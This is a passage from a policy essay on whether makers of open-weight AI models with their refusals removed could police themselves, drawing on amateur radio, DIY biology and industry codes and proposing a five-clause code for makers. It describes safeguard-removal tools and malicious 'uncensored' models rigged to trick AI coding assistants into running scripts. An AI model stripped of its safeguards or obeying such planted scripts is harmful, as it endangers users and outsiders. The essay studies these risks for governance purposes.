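If Hugging Face wanted fewer altered models on its site, it could use the 10a Labs figures to work out the reach of each kind of action.

| Action | Compressed copies removed | Share of the 8,164 known copies |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a typical maker's only model | 0 | 0% |
| Delete that model and every copy of it | about 2 | 0.02% |
| Delete one very prolific maker's 192 models and every copy of them | about 1,800 | 22% |
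| Close the largest redistributor's account | 2,905 | 36% |
| Close the three largest redistributors' accounts | 4,205 | 52% |

Action against a maker achieves little because the copies sit in other people's accounts. Each original has 2.4 copies on average, or 1.9 excluding the prolific maker in the table. A host could also look for the copies, but it would have to know which model each one came from, and some descriptions no longer include that information.

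Redistributors look like a much better target, and 10a Labs calls them the narrowest point in the chain, but the table shows shares of copies, not of models or use. A model that loses one copy may have another in a different account, and its original usually remains on the maker's page. The study does not report how many models have all their copies in the three largest accounts. The largest redistributor's share is somewhat different when measured by downloads. It had 21.5% of the recorded downloads in Sokhansanj's study, while the top five accounts of any kind had 60.6%.

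The lost copies would also be fairly easy to replace. In early 2026 people were uploading between 879 and 1,077 altered models and copies a month, so 4,205 copies amount to four or five months of uploads. Replacing them would take longer than that, because some of those uploads came from the three accounts. But compressing a model takes little skill, and Hugging Face runs a free service that does it.

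When a host deletes a model's page, it stops new downloads from that page but doesn't affect copies elsewhere. Lin and colleagues searched five other hosts, including two Chinese ones with large collections, and found 3,826 of their 11,598 models (33%) there as well. A deletion by Hugging Face would not affect those copies or the files on users' own disks. The developer of one removal tool told NPR that he was working to keep the tool available in case hosts began taking altered models down.

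One case could show how much of this resilience exists in practice. After 10a Labs finished collecting its data, the second-largest redistributor's account disappeared from Hugging Face, along with 936 compressed copies. The study does not explain why. It asserts that the models survive in other copies, which is plausible, but gives no count. Anyone with the list could check how many of the 936 are still available in some form, which would be better evidence than a calculation from averages.

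Closing redistributors' accounts would also hurt people who have nothing to do with altered models. The third-largest redistributor has converted more than 26,000 models, of which 364 had been altered to remove refusals. If Hugging Face closed that account, it would remove about 70 other models for each altered one.

People commonly get open-weight models through redistributors. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed Hugging Face's download records up to August 2025 and found that three organisations that mainly repackage other people's models accounted for more than 22% of downloads of recent models. One of them, a community of about 4,000 people who convert models for Apple computers, is also the fourth-largest redistributor in the 10a Labs study, with 218 altered copies. A clinic that keeps patient notes on its own laptop may well depend on such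 a group for a model small enough to run there.

A host could spare these users by deleting individual copies and leaving the accounts open, but it would need a reliable way to recognise an altered model. Search terms alone are not enough. GPT-5 classified three in ten of the repositories that 10a Labs found with them as something other than altered models, though its classifications were not checked.

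## When hobbyists can police themselves

Radio amateurs share crowded frequencies with little day-to-day help from the government. To police themselves similarly, people who modify AI models would need a reason to restrain one another and a way to do it. Two bodies of research help show whether they have either, one on people who share a natural resource, such as a fishing ground, and the other on companies that sign up to an industry code.

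### Ostrom's conditions

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied what she called common-pool resources. Many people use such a resource, it is difficult to keep anyone out, and whatever one person takes is no longer there for the rest. Each user gains by taking more, but all of them share the damage. *Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990) describes groups that avoided ruining their shared resource without government control or division into private property, though many analysts had concluded that one or the other was necessary.

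About 100 fishers worked the inshore waters at Alanya in Turkey. In the early 1970s they quarrelled over the best spots, sometimes violently. Members of the local cooperative then spent more than a decade working out a rotation. Each September the fishers listed everyone with a licence, named every usable site and drew lots for starting places. Every boat moved one site east each day until January, then one site west each day until May, so all had equal turns at the good spots. A fisher who sneaked into a good spot would meet the person whose turn it was. The few violations were easy to settle at the local coffeehouse. The fishers also left a signed copy of the list with the mayor and the police, and national law gave cooperatives authority over local arrangements.

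Ostrom compared lasting arrangements with failed ones to find what the lasting ones had in common. In the lasting ones, people knew who belonged to the group. The users made rules to fit local conditions and could change them. They watched for violations themselves or appointed people who answered to them. Penalties started small and grew for repeat offenders. The government accepted the group's right to make rules, and in larger systems local groups worked within regional or national bodies, which is known as nesting.

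Shared norms reduce the need for monitoring, because people can expect honesty from one another. But Ostrom cautions in *Governing the Commons* that every group has members who will ignore its norms when they get the chance. People also restrain themselves more if they expect to stay. Fishers who hope their children will work the same waters have more reason to leave some fish than a trawler crew that can move along the coast.

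Ostrom limited her study to groups of 50 to 15,000 people who depended heavily on the resource for income. She left out situations in which the participants could cause "major external harm for others", such as pollution that flows only one way. Much of what worries people about modified AI models is this kind of harm to outsiders.

### Radio frequencies as a shared resource

Bustamante and colleagues found most of Ostrom's conditions in American amateur radio, even though the hobbyists do not earn a living from their frequencies and number far more than 15,000. Two stations that transmit on the same frequency in the same area can interfere with each other, so a frequency can be overused, as a pasture can. The FCC licence, which requires an exam, determines who belongs. Members also have a say when the rules change. The FCC received more than 3,500 comments when it proposed dropping the Morse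 code requirement for the highest class of licence.

Within the FCC's rules, amateur radio operators make many arrangements of their own, such as band plans. They also coordinate repeaters, stations that receive a signal on one frequency and retransmit it on another so that it travels further. Clubs and individuals build repeaters wherever they like, and volunteer councils help them choose frequencies that will not clash, though nobody has to follow the councils' advice.

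Penalties rise in steps. An experienced radio operator may correct a newcomer on the air, and some do it so eagerly that an etiquette guide warns against "radio cops". In New England, a council that coordinates frequencies investigates formal complaints and has a committee settle the dispute. If that fails, the council can turn to the FCC.

Bustamante and colleagues cite a count by Rose (2022) in which only 0.1% of the FCC Enforcement Bureau's actions involved amateur radio. That could mean that amateurs mostly behave well, or that the bureau gives them little attention because they compete for its time with wealthy commercial users.

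The rules make amateur radio operators unusually easy to watch. Galbi explains in *Revolutionary Ideas for Radio Regulation* that an American operator must transmit a call sign at the end of each conversation and at least every ten minutes during it. Anyone can use the call sign to find the holder's name and address in a public database. The rules also forbid codes that hide a message's meaning, so other amateurs can hear what an operator is doing. In the early 2000s, Galbi judged that interference between amateurs was not a significant policy problem, and he credited courtesy, adaptability and coordination by consensus.

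Neither work measured interference or tested which condition keeps it low. Citizens Band radio, a personal radio service that required little more than registration, is a rough comparison. Bustamante and colleagues mention that it was notoriously congested at its height in the 1970s. The congestion fits the idea that membership rules help, but it may only reflect the service's popularity.

### Codes without penalties

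Trade associations often write codes of conduct that they have little power to enforce, partly because competition law limits how far rival firms may punish one another. The best-studied example is Responsible Care, which the main association of American chemical manufacturers launched in 1989. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and public opinion had turned against the whole industry.

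According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the program required every member of the association to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. Companies had to reduce their waste, for example, but the codes didn't specify by how much, and companies assessed their own progress. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

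To test whether the program changed behavior, King and Lenox used emissions reports that 3,606 chemical plants filed with the government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared plants with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. Members also improved more slowly than non-members in one analysis, but the difference was not statistically significant in another that controlled for fixed differences between companies. King and Lenox were wary of concluding that the program did harm, but they found no evidence that it made members improve faster.

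Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, reached a more negative conclusion. They used data up to 2001 and a method meant to correct for differences between companies that join and those that don't. They estimated that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the program. One possible explanation is that a poor performer could join, look like the other members and face less pressure to improve. In 2005 the program began requiring independent outside certification, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*.

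King and Lenox contrast this record with the American nuclear industry's, which set up its own safety institute after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The institute twice passed its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. A scholar who studied the institute called the regulator a "gorilla in the closet". In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King similarly concludes that programs that work tend to rely on impartial checks and on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation.

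An unenforced code could work better for hobbyists than for chemical companies. Cutting emissions costs money, while writing an honest label for a model takes a few minutes. Hobbyists may also care more than companies do about what their peers think of them. But the chemical association at least knew who its members were and where to find them.

### The three hobbies compared

The table compares the three hobbies on the conditions that seem to make self-policing work. DIY biology has two answers in several rows because working in a shared lab is so different from working in a bedroom closet.

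| Condition | Amateur radio | DIY biology | Model modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do members suffer from each other's misconduct? | Yes, through interference | In a shared lab, yes; otherwise mainly through reputation | Sometimes from bad models; from misuse, mainly through reputation |
| Can misconduct be seen? | Usually, by anyone in range | Often in a shared lab, rarely at home | Publication can, private use cannot |
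| Are participants identifiable? | Yes, by call sign | Lab members are; people at home often are not | Makers by account name; users hardly at all |
| Is there something scarce to withhold? | Licences and access to some repeaters | Lab space, equipment and some materials | Hosting and help, but not the weights |
| Can harm be undone? | Interference stops when the transmission stops | Usually, but not if a harmful organism spreads | A published model cannot be recalled |
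| Does a regulator stand behind the group? | Yes, the FCC | Partly, through general biosafety law | No regulator specific to the hobby |

Community biology labs come closest to radio clubs. Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, reports that some labs interview applicants, require people to work in pairs or groups, and make a code of ethics a condition of membership. A member who handles cultures carelessly endangers the person at the next bench, who can see it happen and tell the managers. Sundaram's evidence comes largely from interviews with practitioners, so it shows what labs intend better than it shows how often people break the rules. It also doesn't cover people who work alone. Kay Aull set up her lab in a closet, where no club could bar her from working.

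Model makers do much of their work in public, where anyone can see which account published a model and read its description, if there is one. But an account name is easy to replace. And although a radio amateur has to transmit to break the rules, someone can misuse a local model without revealing anything to other hobbyists.

Hobbyists also have little to withhold from a maker who ignores them. A redistributor can decline to compress a model, but someone else will probably do it. Hosting is more valuable to makers, but the hosts are companies that do not answer to them.

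Penalties that start mild and increase with repeat offences work less well for altered AI models, because a published model can't be withdrawn. In amateur radio, a mild rebuke works well because a newcomer's first mistake usually wastes a few minutes of other operators' time, although interfering with a distress call could lead to a death. If someone's first offence is to publish an altered version of a very capable model, a rebuke comes too late to keep others from copying and using it.

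A norm that nearly all makers follow may also have almost no effect on which models are available. If 99 makers decline to alter a model and the hundredth does it well, everyone who wants the altered model can have it. A fishery, by contrast, can survive a few cheats because each takes only part of the catch.

There are roughly 1,000 makers, which is within Ostrom's range, but the group has changed very quickly. The fishers of Alanya took a decade to settle their rules, while many makers arrived within months of the first automated tool. Makers who publish one model and stop are more like the trawler crew than the family that expects to stay.

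Makers may still have rules of their own, such as customs among the more prolific makers that researchers have not recorded. Ostrom warned that analysts who see no government enforcer often wrongly assume that there is no enforcement.

### Who bears the harm

The most important difference between amateur radio and model modification is who gets hurt. When one amateur's signal drowns out another's conversation, the second amateur notices at once and wants it to stop. Amateurs can therefore enforce good behavior out of self-interest, without any special concern for the public.

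When someone uses a modified model to write a fraudulent message, the victim is usually a stranger to the hobby. The victim is unlikely to learn which model wrote the message, so could not complain to the maker's peers even if they were willing to listen. The maker loses nothing and may never hear of the fraud. Ostrom excluded problems of this kind, such as a factory polluting a river for people downstream, from her study, so her findings give no reason to expect makers to solve this one by themselves.

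Radio amateurs can also harm outsiders. On some frequencies they are secondary users, and the law forbids them from causing harmful interference to the services that have priority. Those outsiders' protection therefore does not depend on the amateurs' customs.

Some misconduct by makers does hurt other hobbyists. A maker may misstate which model a release came from, or fail to mention that the alteration made the model less accurate. People who download it waste their time or get worse answers, so they have a reason to object. They can also test the model and publish what they find, so norms about honest labels and known side effects have a better chance of working than norms against misuse. The main difficulty is that someone has to run the tests before anyone can complain.

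### The fear of a scandal

A hobbyist might reply that harm to outsiders eventually hurts the hobby too, so everyone in it has a selfish reason to prevent misuse. One notorious crime could lead lawmakers to restrict open-weight models, or hosts to ban altered ones, which would hurt careful hobbyists as well as careless ones.

Companies share this sort of risk. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), cite research by Jarrell and Peltzman in which a recall by one drug company lowered the value of 50 rivals' shares by 1%. They also quote the founding chairman of the nuclear industry's safety institute, who said after Three Mile Island that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee". In their own study of chemical companies, an accident at one firm did more damage to the others after a major crisis in the industry, but the damage shrank after the industry set up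 Responsible Care, its self-regulation program.

Fear of a shared disgrace can therefore bring an industry together, but the pollution studies raise doubts about whether the industry then behaves better. Responsible Care seems to have protected chemical companies from one another's accidents without making its members cut toxic emissions faster. It may have helped in ways that emissions data don't measure, such as preparing for emergencies. King and Lenox offer another explanation. Overfishing hurts fishers whatever the public thinks, but pollution hurt chemical companies mainly through their reputation, which an association can also protect with public relations. Hobbyists who feared a scandal could likewise write a reassuring code and carry on as before.

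Concern for reputation can help a group discipline its members when they can measure one another's conduct. *Banks' Reputation Commons* examines the New York Clearing House Association, which commercial banks formed because a loss of confidence in one bank could spread to others in a panic. The banks had cooperated before, and they could use their transactions to measure what each bank contributed and took out. Hobbyists have no comparable record of what people do with the models they modify.

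DIY biologists probably feel the threat more than makers do. Sundaram writes that they have a strong incentive to behave responsibly and to be seen doing so. A community lab could lose its premises, members and reputation, while a maker with a pseudonym and one published model has much less to lose. Misuse may not cause a scandal, because a crime committed with a local model may never be traced to that model.

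Makers are also tempted to leave restraint to others. Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. A maker who holds back gives up something now but barely changes the chance of a new law if hundreds of others keep publishing. Some may prepare to evade restrictions, as the tool developer who spoke to NPR was doing, instead of trying to avert them.

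Fear of regulation should weigh more heavily on those with more to lose. In the chemical industry, big companies with familiar names were the most likely to join Responsible Care. Among those who handle modified models, the nearest equivalents are hosts and the largest redistributors. A redistributor that deals mostly in unmodified models would lose far more if its account were closed than if it dropped the modified ones. People who only run unmodified models would also suffer if lawmakers restricted open weights, but they have no influence over makers of modified models whom they have never heard of.

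## Codes of conduct and whether they bind

A code of conduct can teach newcomers how to behave and give critics a standard to point to, but it may do little to restrain a member who disagrees with it. Amateur biologists and radio amateurs both have well-known codes, neither of which sets out penalties. People who modify AI models seem to have no comparable code, although some have said publicly what they think they owe to others.

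### The two DIYbio codes

DIYbio.org held two congresses in 2011 to draft a code of ethics for amateur biologists. In May, delegates from Denmark, England, France, Germany and Ireland met at the London School of Economics. In July, members of six American groups, including Genspace from Brooklyn and BioCurious from Silicon Valley, met in San Francisco. The *DIYbio Code of Ethics* preserves the text written at each meeting.

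Todd Kuiken of the Woodrow Wilson Center, a think tank in Washington, organised the meetings with Jason Bobe, a co-founder of DIYbio.org. In Scientific American's *Should We Fear DIY Biologists' Use of Cutting-Edge Gene-Editing Technology?* (2016), Kuiken recalled that the community then had one shared laboratory and a loose collection of groups with varying expertise. The organisers thought the community needed principles before it took on more sophisticated projects. They also believed that rules would work only if the groups developed and agreed on them together.

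Each congress produced a list of one-line principles, seven from the Americans and ten from the Europeans.

| Where the principle appears | Principles |
|---|---|
| Both codes | Transparency, safety, open access, education, peaceful purposes |
| North American code only | Environment, tinkering |
| European code only | Modesty, community, respect, responsibility, accountability |

The Americans put open access first and ended with a defence of tinkering, which they said leads to insight and then innovation. The Europeans began with transparency and safety. They told members to "know you don't know everything", to answer other people's concerns honestly and to remain accountable for upholding the code. Both codes include the principle of using biotechnology only for peaceful purposes, but the Americans wrote "should" where the Europeans wrote "must".

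The European code sets higher expectations for how members deal with outsiders, but neither code makes anyone responsible for checking compliance. Mehlman, Conlon and Pearlman (2023) point out in *Governing nonconventional genetic experimentation* that both codes cover safety in three words: "Adopt safe practices". For a few years, DIYbio.org ran a service where beginners could ask volunteer experts safety questions, but it closed the service because of the cost of liability insurance.

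DIYbio.org's *Codes* page labels both texts drafts, and nobody has formally revised either. The association more or less stopped operating in 2018. The Global Community Bio Summit, a newer gathering of amateur biologists, wrote *Community Ethics* (2019), which lists 12 principles and follows each with questions. One question under safety is how members can "embrace safe practices within unconventional contexts". The drafters chose questions partly because participants' values differed too much for a single set of rules. The questions may start a useful discussion in a lab, but they set no rule that a member could break. A year later the community released a 260-page biosafety handbook with the practical detail that the codes lack, such as advice that every lab should have someone to screen projects.

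### The dispute over gene-editing kits

In late 2015 the biologist Josie Zayner began raising money online for home kits that use CRISPR, a cheap and precise gene-editing method. The campaign brought in more than $69,000, nearly seven times its goal. A newspaper story by Krieger (2016), *Biologist's gene-editing kit lets do-it-yourselfers play God at the kitchen table*, drew wider attention to the project and described Zayner putting dishes of modified organisms on a refrigerator shelf next to the vegetables.

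Kuiken criticised the campaign that March because its video showed Petri dishes stored beside food, which did not seem to comply with DIYbio.org's code. He did not mind amateurs having the technique, since they already used other tools to assemble DNA in the same microorganisms.

Zayner replied in Popular Science's *Is DIY Kitchen CRISPR A Class Issue?* that it was classist to expect everyone to have the money and space for a second refrigerator. "Who gets to determine what is safe?" she asked. She wanted to reach people who could not afford a lab's $100 monthly fee, and said federal research guidelines exempted the bacteria and yeast she used. Tom Burkett, who founded a community lab in Baltimore, answered that biosafety experts decide what is safe, not well-off hobbyists. He feared her example would get someone hurt or lead to regulation that limited everyone's access.

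The code could not settle this argument because it does not name specific practices. Burkett relied on the habits of professional laboratories and Zayner on the low hazard of the organisms. Either could claim to have adopted safe practices, and no person or committee had the authority to decide who was right.

Another objection appears in *Governance* (Koeng, 2016), a thread on the DIYbio mailing list about Kuiken's article. Kuiken had argued that rules work only when people agree on them together. A member named Pieter wrote that after five years and many projects that were not open, peaceful or modest, "together" no longer included everybody. He thought Zayner's kits represented the hobby better than a code from 2011 did.

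Pieter had a point about membership, since delegates from a few groups could hardly make promises for everyone who took up the hobby later. Some amateurs had also held a rival ethic from the start. *The Promissory Visions of DIYbio* describes the Biopunk Manifesto, which Meredith Patterson presented in 2010. The manifesto asserted a right to self-directed research and accepted responsibility for its effects on others. But it rejected as "paternalistic" the precautionary principle, the idea that people should hold back when a harm is possible but uncertain. Members of r/LocalLLaMA also call the filters in AI models "paternalistic".

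His objection is weaker for safety rules, because a duty not to endanger other people doesn't depend on having attended a meeting. Someone who falls ill from contaminated food has the same complaint whether or not the refrigerator's owner signed a code. A clause is therefore more likely to persuade newcomers if it gives a reason they would accept anyway. Consent matters more for rules that express a group's preferences, such as an expectation that members share their data, and for penalties a group wants to impose.

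Zayner's critics could cite the code, but it did not stop her. She went on selling kits, and in 2017 she injected herself on a livestream with DNA intended to make her muscles grow.

### Codes that come with a laboratory

In *Biosafety in DIY-bio laboratories* (2021), Sundaram argues that debates about regulating DIY biology tend to ignore how much its labs already regulate themselves. She wants policymakers to treat these labs as a legitimate part of science and to pay attention to their norms. She also asks whether an unregulated activity must be unsafe, and whether official oversight necessarily makes practice safer.

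The rules of individual labs support her. BioCurious requires members to run every project past its safety group and to tell the lab about chemicals and other supplies before bringing them in. Members may not inject anyone with anything, and they must keep genetically modified material in the lab where they made it. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* adds that everyone who works in BioCurious's wet lab must take a safety orientation, whatever their qualifications, and that a committee can reject an experiment. These rules are specific enough for members to know when they have broken one. Each member also accepts them on joining, so Pieter's objection does not apply.

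Interviews suggest that social pressure helps too. For *Make your own laboratory*, Eireiner (2025) interviewed 23 DIY biologists in Canada, Britain and Germany. Canadian participants told her that they oversee and guide one another, and one thought it was hard to succeed at the hobby without the community. Another believed that regulators trusted his lab and did not group it with Zayner. The Canadian magazine Maclean's also cites a survey to counter the popular image of biohackers working alone in basements.

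Kuiken thinks amateurs have been more forward-looking than professional scientists. The amateurs discussed principles before attempting advanced projects, whereas much of the debate about experiments that made bird flu more transmissible took place when the research was already under review for publication.

The safety record looks good but is hard to interpret. Mehlman and colleagues found no reports of dangerous lapses in community labs and concluded that self-regulation was adequate for now. They also noted that work with dangerous infectious agents requires more sophistication than most home laboratories have. Kuiken likewise wrote that creating a deadly virus was far beyond a typical DIY biologist. A hobby whose members can't do much damage would have a good record with or without a code. Self-regulation would be harder if the tools became easier to use.

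There is the least evidence about people who work alone. Eireiner warns that her sample may underrepresent them because she recruited through events, community labs and referrals. *Envisioning grassroots science* describes the movement as governing itself through communal oversight and "a loosely shared ethos", without institutional supervision. Such an ethos has less influence on people whose experiments nobody else sees.

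Even organised groups can have trouble settling how much authority an oversight body should have. During the COVID-19 pandemic, volunteers around the world worked together through Just One Giant Lab, an online platform. Wexler, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating biosafety concerns within COVID-19 do-it-yourself (DIY) science*, found that it was the first global DIY biology initiative to create a biosafety board and formal guidelines for groups in several places. But participants disagreed about whether the board should advise groups or have mandatory oversight of them.

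Sundaram's argument therefore holds up well for shared labs and less well for people working at home. A lab's code is effective partly because the lab controls a room and equipment that members want to use. Hobbyists who modify models do not need a shared room, and the closest thing they have is an account with a model host, which they can lose.

### Radio etiquette

Radio amateurs have had a written code since 1928, when Paul Segal listed six qualities. In ARRL's current version, *The Radio Amateur's Code*, the amateur is considerate, loyal, progressive, friendly, balanced and patriotic. A considerate amateur avoids spoiling other people's enjoyment of the hobby, and a balanced one does not let it interfere with family or work. The code is less specific than BioCurious's rules, but it has lasted much longer.

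Part of the reason, according to the historian Kristen Haring in *The Rich History of Ham Radio Culture*, is that ARRL has printed the six qualities at the front of its annual handbook since the 1920s, so newcomers met them alongside the technical lessons. An older version called the amateur "gentlemanly" instead of considerate, and being gentlemanly included keeping the promises that ARRL made to the public and the government on amateurs' behalf. Newspapers often reprinted the list as if it were a neutral description of hobbyists. This made it good publicity as well as instruction, so it is poor evidence of how amateurs behaved. ARRL has also kept the wording up to date, whereas nobody has updated the DIYbio codes.

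Much radio etiquette was never in the code. Handbooks told operators not to transmit on a frequency that someone was already using. Amateurs also understood that they should not repeat what they overheard. Haring retells a magazine story about a teenager who listened in on a shortwave receiver and embarrassed a radio amateur by repeating personal details. The story's writer helped the teenager get a licence, on the theory that "no ham dares tell what he knows about another", since other people could gossip about him too once he was on the air.

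This unwritten rule worked because everyone was exposed to everyone else. People who run AI models privately are not exposed in this way.

Some amateur radio operators broke the etiquette themselves in order to defend it. In the early 1950s, an operator in upstate New York called offenders "louse" and "hollow head" on the air. His supporters said name-calling was the strongest punishment available to them, because they could not take away anyone's licence.

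Band plans are also voluntary, but they have some legal support. The FCC's *General standards* require amateur radio operators to follow "good engineering and good amateur practice" in anything the rules don't specifically cover. They also require operators to cooperate in choosing channels, so, as ARRL puts it, no one "owns" a frequency. The standards don't mention band plans, but a plan that nearly everyone follows is good evidence of what counts as good practice.

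In April 1998 ARRL asked the FCC to confirm this reading by declaring that an operator who departed from a band plan and interfered with people following it would be breaking the rules (ARRL 1998). The FCC treated the request as a proposal for new rules. ARRL objected that it wanted band plans to stay voluntary and was only asking what "good amateur practice" meant, and it cited a similar statement an FCC official had made in 1983. On ARRL's view, amateurs may ignore a band plan as long as they don't interfere with people following it.

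A code can therefore have legal effects without becoming law, if a law or contract uses a general phrase that the code helps to explain. If hosts required makers to follow "good practice" when publishing altered models, for example, a makers' code could explain what that meant. Similarly, in biology, Mehlman and colleagues would like courts to presume that an experimenter acted reasonably if a voluntary review board had approved the project and the experimenter followed its advice.

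### What makers say they owe

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed the automated tool for removing safeguards that NPR reported on, is one of the few people in this field to defend it under his own name. He told NPR that criminal use of AI models is "a corollary of what AI models are: namely, tools". In a November 2026 interview with Stokel-Walker, he said that removing a model's safeguards, which he calls censorship, only turns it into an "answering machine".

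The evidence on side effects does not support the last part of this claim, because altered models have also changed in ways unrelated to refusal. Even if a model were a neutral tool, its maker could still owe users some information about it, just as people who sell ladders state how much weight they can carry.

Weidmann also objects that a few companies decide what is acceptable. He told NPR that this creates a "stifling intellectual climate", and he argues that unequal access would entrench the powerful. This is a serious argument about who should have access, but it doesn't justify hiding from users what a maker changed. Someone who distrusts large companies' hidden choices should want makers to disclose theirs too.

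Andrew Arditi, whose 2024 research helped lay the scientific basis for the most popular removal method, is less certain, telling Stokel-Walker, "I honestly feel a bit torn." Hobbyists therefore can't expect a consensus from the researchers who know the technique best.

A company that sells access to altered models gives a more practical reason for removing refusals. Its co-founder told SC Media that it wants defenders to "move as fast as possible" by modelling what attackers do. The company offers a moderation layer but leaves customers to decide what restrictions to add, so responsibility passes to them. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, compared such models to "sociopaths" and predicted that people would use them for harm.

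Makers often pass responsibility to users in writing. Some model pages ask visitors to confirm that they are adults and will use the model lawfully. Stokel-Walker found an altered version of GLM-5.3 whose files were available only to people who had accepted its conditions.

Terms like these commit users to very little. A promise to obey the law repeats a duty the user already has, and ticking a box does not prove anyone's age. The maker usually promises nothing in return about the model's accuracy or how it will answer someone in distress. The terms also appear only on the maker's page. If someone reposts a compressed copy elsewhere without them, people who download that copy will not have agreed to anything.

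Codes of conduct may still do some good by warning casual visitors that the model is unusual and giving a maker or host grounds for cutting off someone who boasts about breaking the rules. But they mainly help the maker, who can later say that users accepted the responsibility.

### A draft code for makers

A code for makers should be specific enough that a stranger could tell whether someone had followed it. It should also have a named person or group to revise it, which the DIYbio codes lacked. The 22 accounts that produced almost a third of the original altered models could adopt one without waiting for the other thousand makers. They could not bind the others, but they could set an example that newcomers would see. A first version might have five clauses:

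1. Name the exact model you started from.
2. State what you removed.
3. Report the tests you ran, including any with bad results, or say that you ran none.
4. Keep the model's warnings for people who may harm themselves.
5. Do not market the model for crime.

Complying with the first clause takes one line. A maker might object that a name proves nothing, and recent malware supports this. A scan of every public model on Hugging Face in November 2026 found five "uncensored" models that someone had rigged to infect users' computers or trick their AI coding assistants into running a script. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), people had downloaded them 2,428 times. The most popular had a well-known maker's name in its title. Makers could therefore publish a checksum, a short string that is computed from a file and changes if anyone alters the file.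 A compressed copy has a different checksum from the original, so the redistributor would have to publish one too. Neither checksum would show that its publisher was honest, but a link to the original would at least let users ask the maker whether a copy was genuine.

Makers have a stronger reason to resist the second clause, because a host that wants to delete altered models will find the labelled ones first. If hosts remove only models whose makers are candid, other makers will learn to disclose less. The clause would therefore work best if hosts treated an undisclosed alteration as worse than a disclosed one. Makers have already put such labels on thousands of searchable models, so the clause would probably do little more to help criminals find them. The label is more useful to people who are not looking for an altered model, such as a programmer who picks a small one for a homework helper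 because it is popular. It should also be precise, since a model that no longer refuses to write violent fiction is different from one that refuses nothing.

Testing takes time, and makers who grade their own work may choose flattering tests. The maker of the altered GLM-5.3 reports that the model refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. That figure measures how thoroughly refusals were removed, but not whether the model's other answers got worse. The clause should therefore ask makers for at least one accuracy test, run on the original and the altered model at the same level of compression. A single test may still miss damage. One altered Qwen model barely changed on a broad exam but did worse on TruthfulQA, so reporting only the exam would have made the model look almost undamaged. Other hobbyists can repeat a published test and challenge the result. A maker with an old laptop can comply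 by stating that they ran no tests.

The fourth clause is the most controversial. It would keep a model's suggestion to seek help when a user seems to be talking about themselves, but would not require the model to refuse anything. Weidmann and others might still call this the same paternalism they are trying to escape. A novelist may not want a helpline number in the middle of a scene about suicide, so users could switch the suggestion off for fiction. Lin and colleagues report that people have used altered models to produce material related to self-harm, and Hunter's worry about models encouraging isolated users applies here too. The warning protects the person using the model, so the maker can't assume that leaving it out will harm only strangers.

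A maker could also object that nobody knows how to keep these warnings. Refusal and caution seem to be partly linked, and no published test shows that a maker can reliably remove refusals while keeping the caution for people in distress. Until one does, the clause should ask makers to test the model on a few messages from people in distress before and after the change, and to say plainly if the warnings have gone. This duty is weaker than a requirement to keep the warnings, but makers can fulfil it now.

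Critics of the last clause can say that criminals do not need an advertisement, and that security testers legitimately want models that can attack computers. The wording should allow for these testers by permitting descriptions such as "for authorised security testing" but not boasts about working ransomware, which appeal to a different audience. Stokel-Walker found one model whose page described it as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and whose creators said that tests had produced working ransomware. Breaches would be easy to spot because marketing is public.

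The clause might not change much else. In October 2026, Hugging Face removed an altered GLM-5.3 whose title advertised it for offensive cyber work. A month later, the same maker was still offering an altered GLM-5.3 there under a title that didn't mention that use.

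## Exams, training and mentoring

A maker who has never seen a code of conduct can't follow it. Amateur radio addresses this by testing newcomers on the rules before they may transmit. Citizens Band (CB) radio, a simpler American service for the general public, had rules but no test, and by the mid-1970s the FCC was calling violations rampant. Some DIY biology labs require training, but people who work at home can skip it.

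### The radio exam

Candidates for an American amateur radio licence can read every possible question before the exam. Each level of exam has a public list of questions, called a pool, which must be at least ten times as long as the exam and normally lasts four years, as ARRL's *Download or Print Amateur Radio Question Pools* explains. The entry exam, for the Technician class, has 35 questions, so its pool needs at least 350. The pool in force since July 2026 has 409, according to ARRL's *New Technician Question Pool Takes Effect July 1* (2026). It covers ten topics. Each topic has up to six groups of 10 to 14 questions, according to *Dissecting Your Technician Exam 2026-2030*.

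Volunteers run the exam, and most of them are ARRL members. About a quarter of the exam's questions are about conduct. Bustamante and colleagues counted six on the FCC's rules and three on operating procedures, based on an older pool of 422 questions. The new pool has the same number of topics and is nearly as long, so the balance has probably changed little. Most of the other questions are technical, because an operator who doesn't understand a transmitter can break the rules by accident.

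A new Technician may use the 17 amateur bands above 50 megahertz. Passing the General exam gives access to all 29 amateur bands, and passing the Amateur Extra exam gives access to every frequency within them. Candidates must take the exams in that order. Many people seem content with the first license, since about half of all licensees in 2022 were Technicians.

A candidate can pass the amateur radio exam by memorising the question pool. FCC commissioner James Quello complained of a similar weakness when the FCC abolished its licences for technicians in several other radio services. He thought a good test could save the FCC from "tracking down trouble after it develops", but in *Concurring Statement of FCC Commissioner James H. Quello* (1984) he called the existing program "essentially a paper exercise", partly because the FCC updated the questions too rarely to keep them from circulating.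 Amateur radio's questions circulate by design, so a pass is weak evidence of technical skill, although candidates who memorise the answers about the rules do learn the rules.

### What a licence adds to the test

Passing the exam also gives a newcomer a call sign, which anyone can look up. Bustamante and colleagues argue that the licence also has a social meaning, because its holder accepts the conditions of belonging to the community. In Ostrom's terms, the licence defines who is a member.

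A licence also gives operators something to lose. An operator whose licence the FCC revokes still owns a working radio, but needs other people to talk to. Other amateurs can check the public database, see that the operator has lost the right to transmit, and refuse to talk or report the operator to the FCC. The licence is therefore worth having partly because other licensees care about it.

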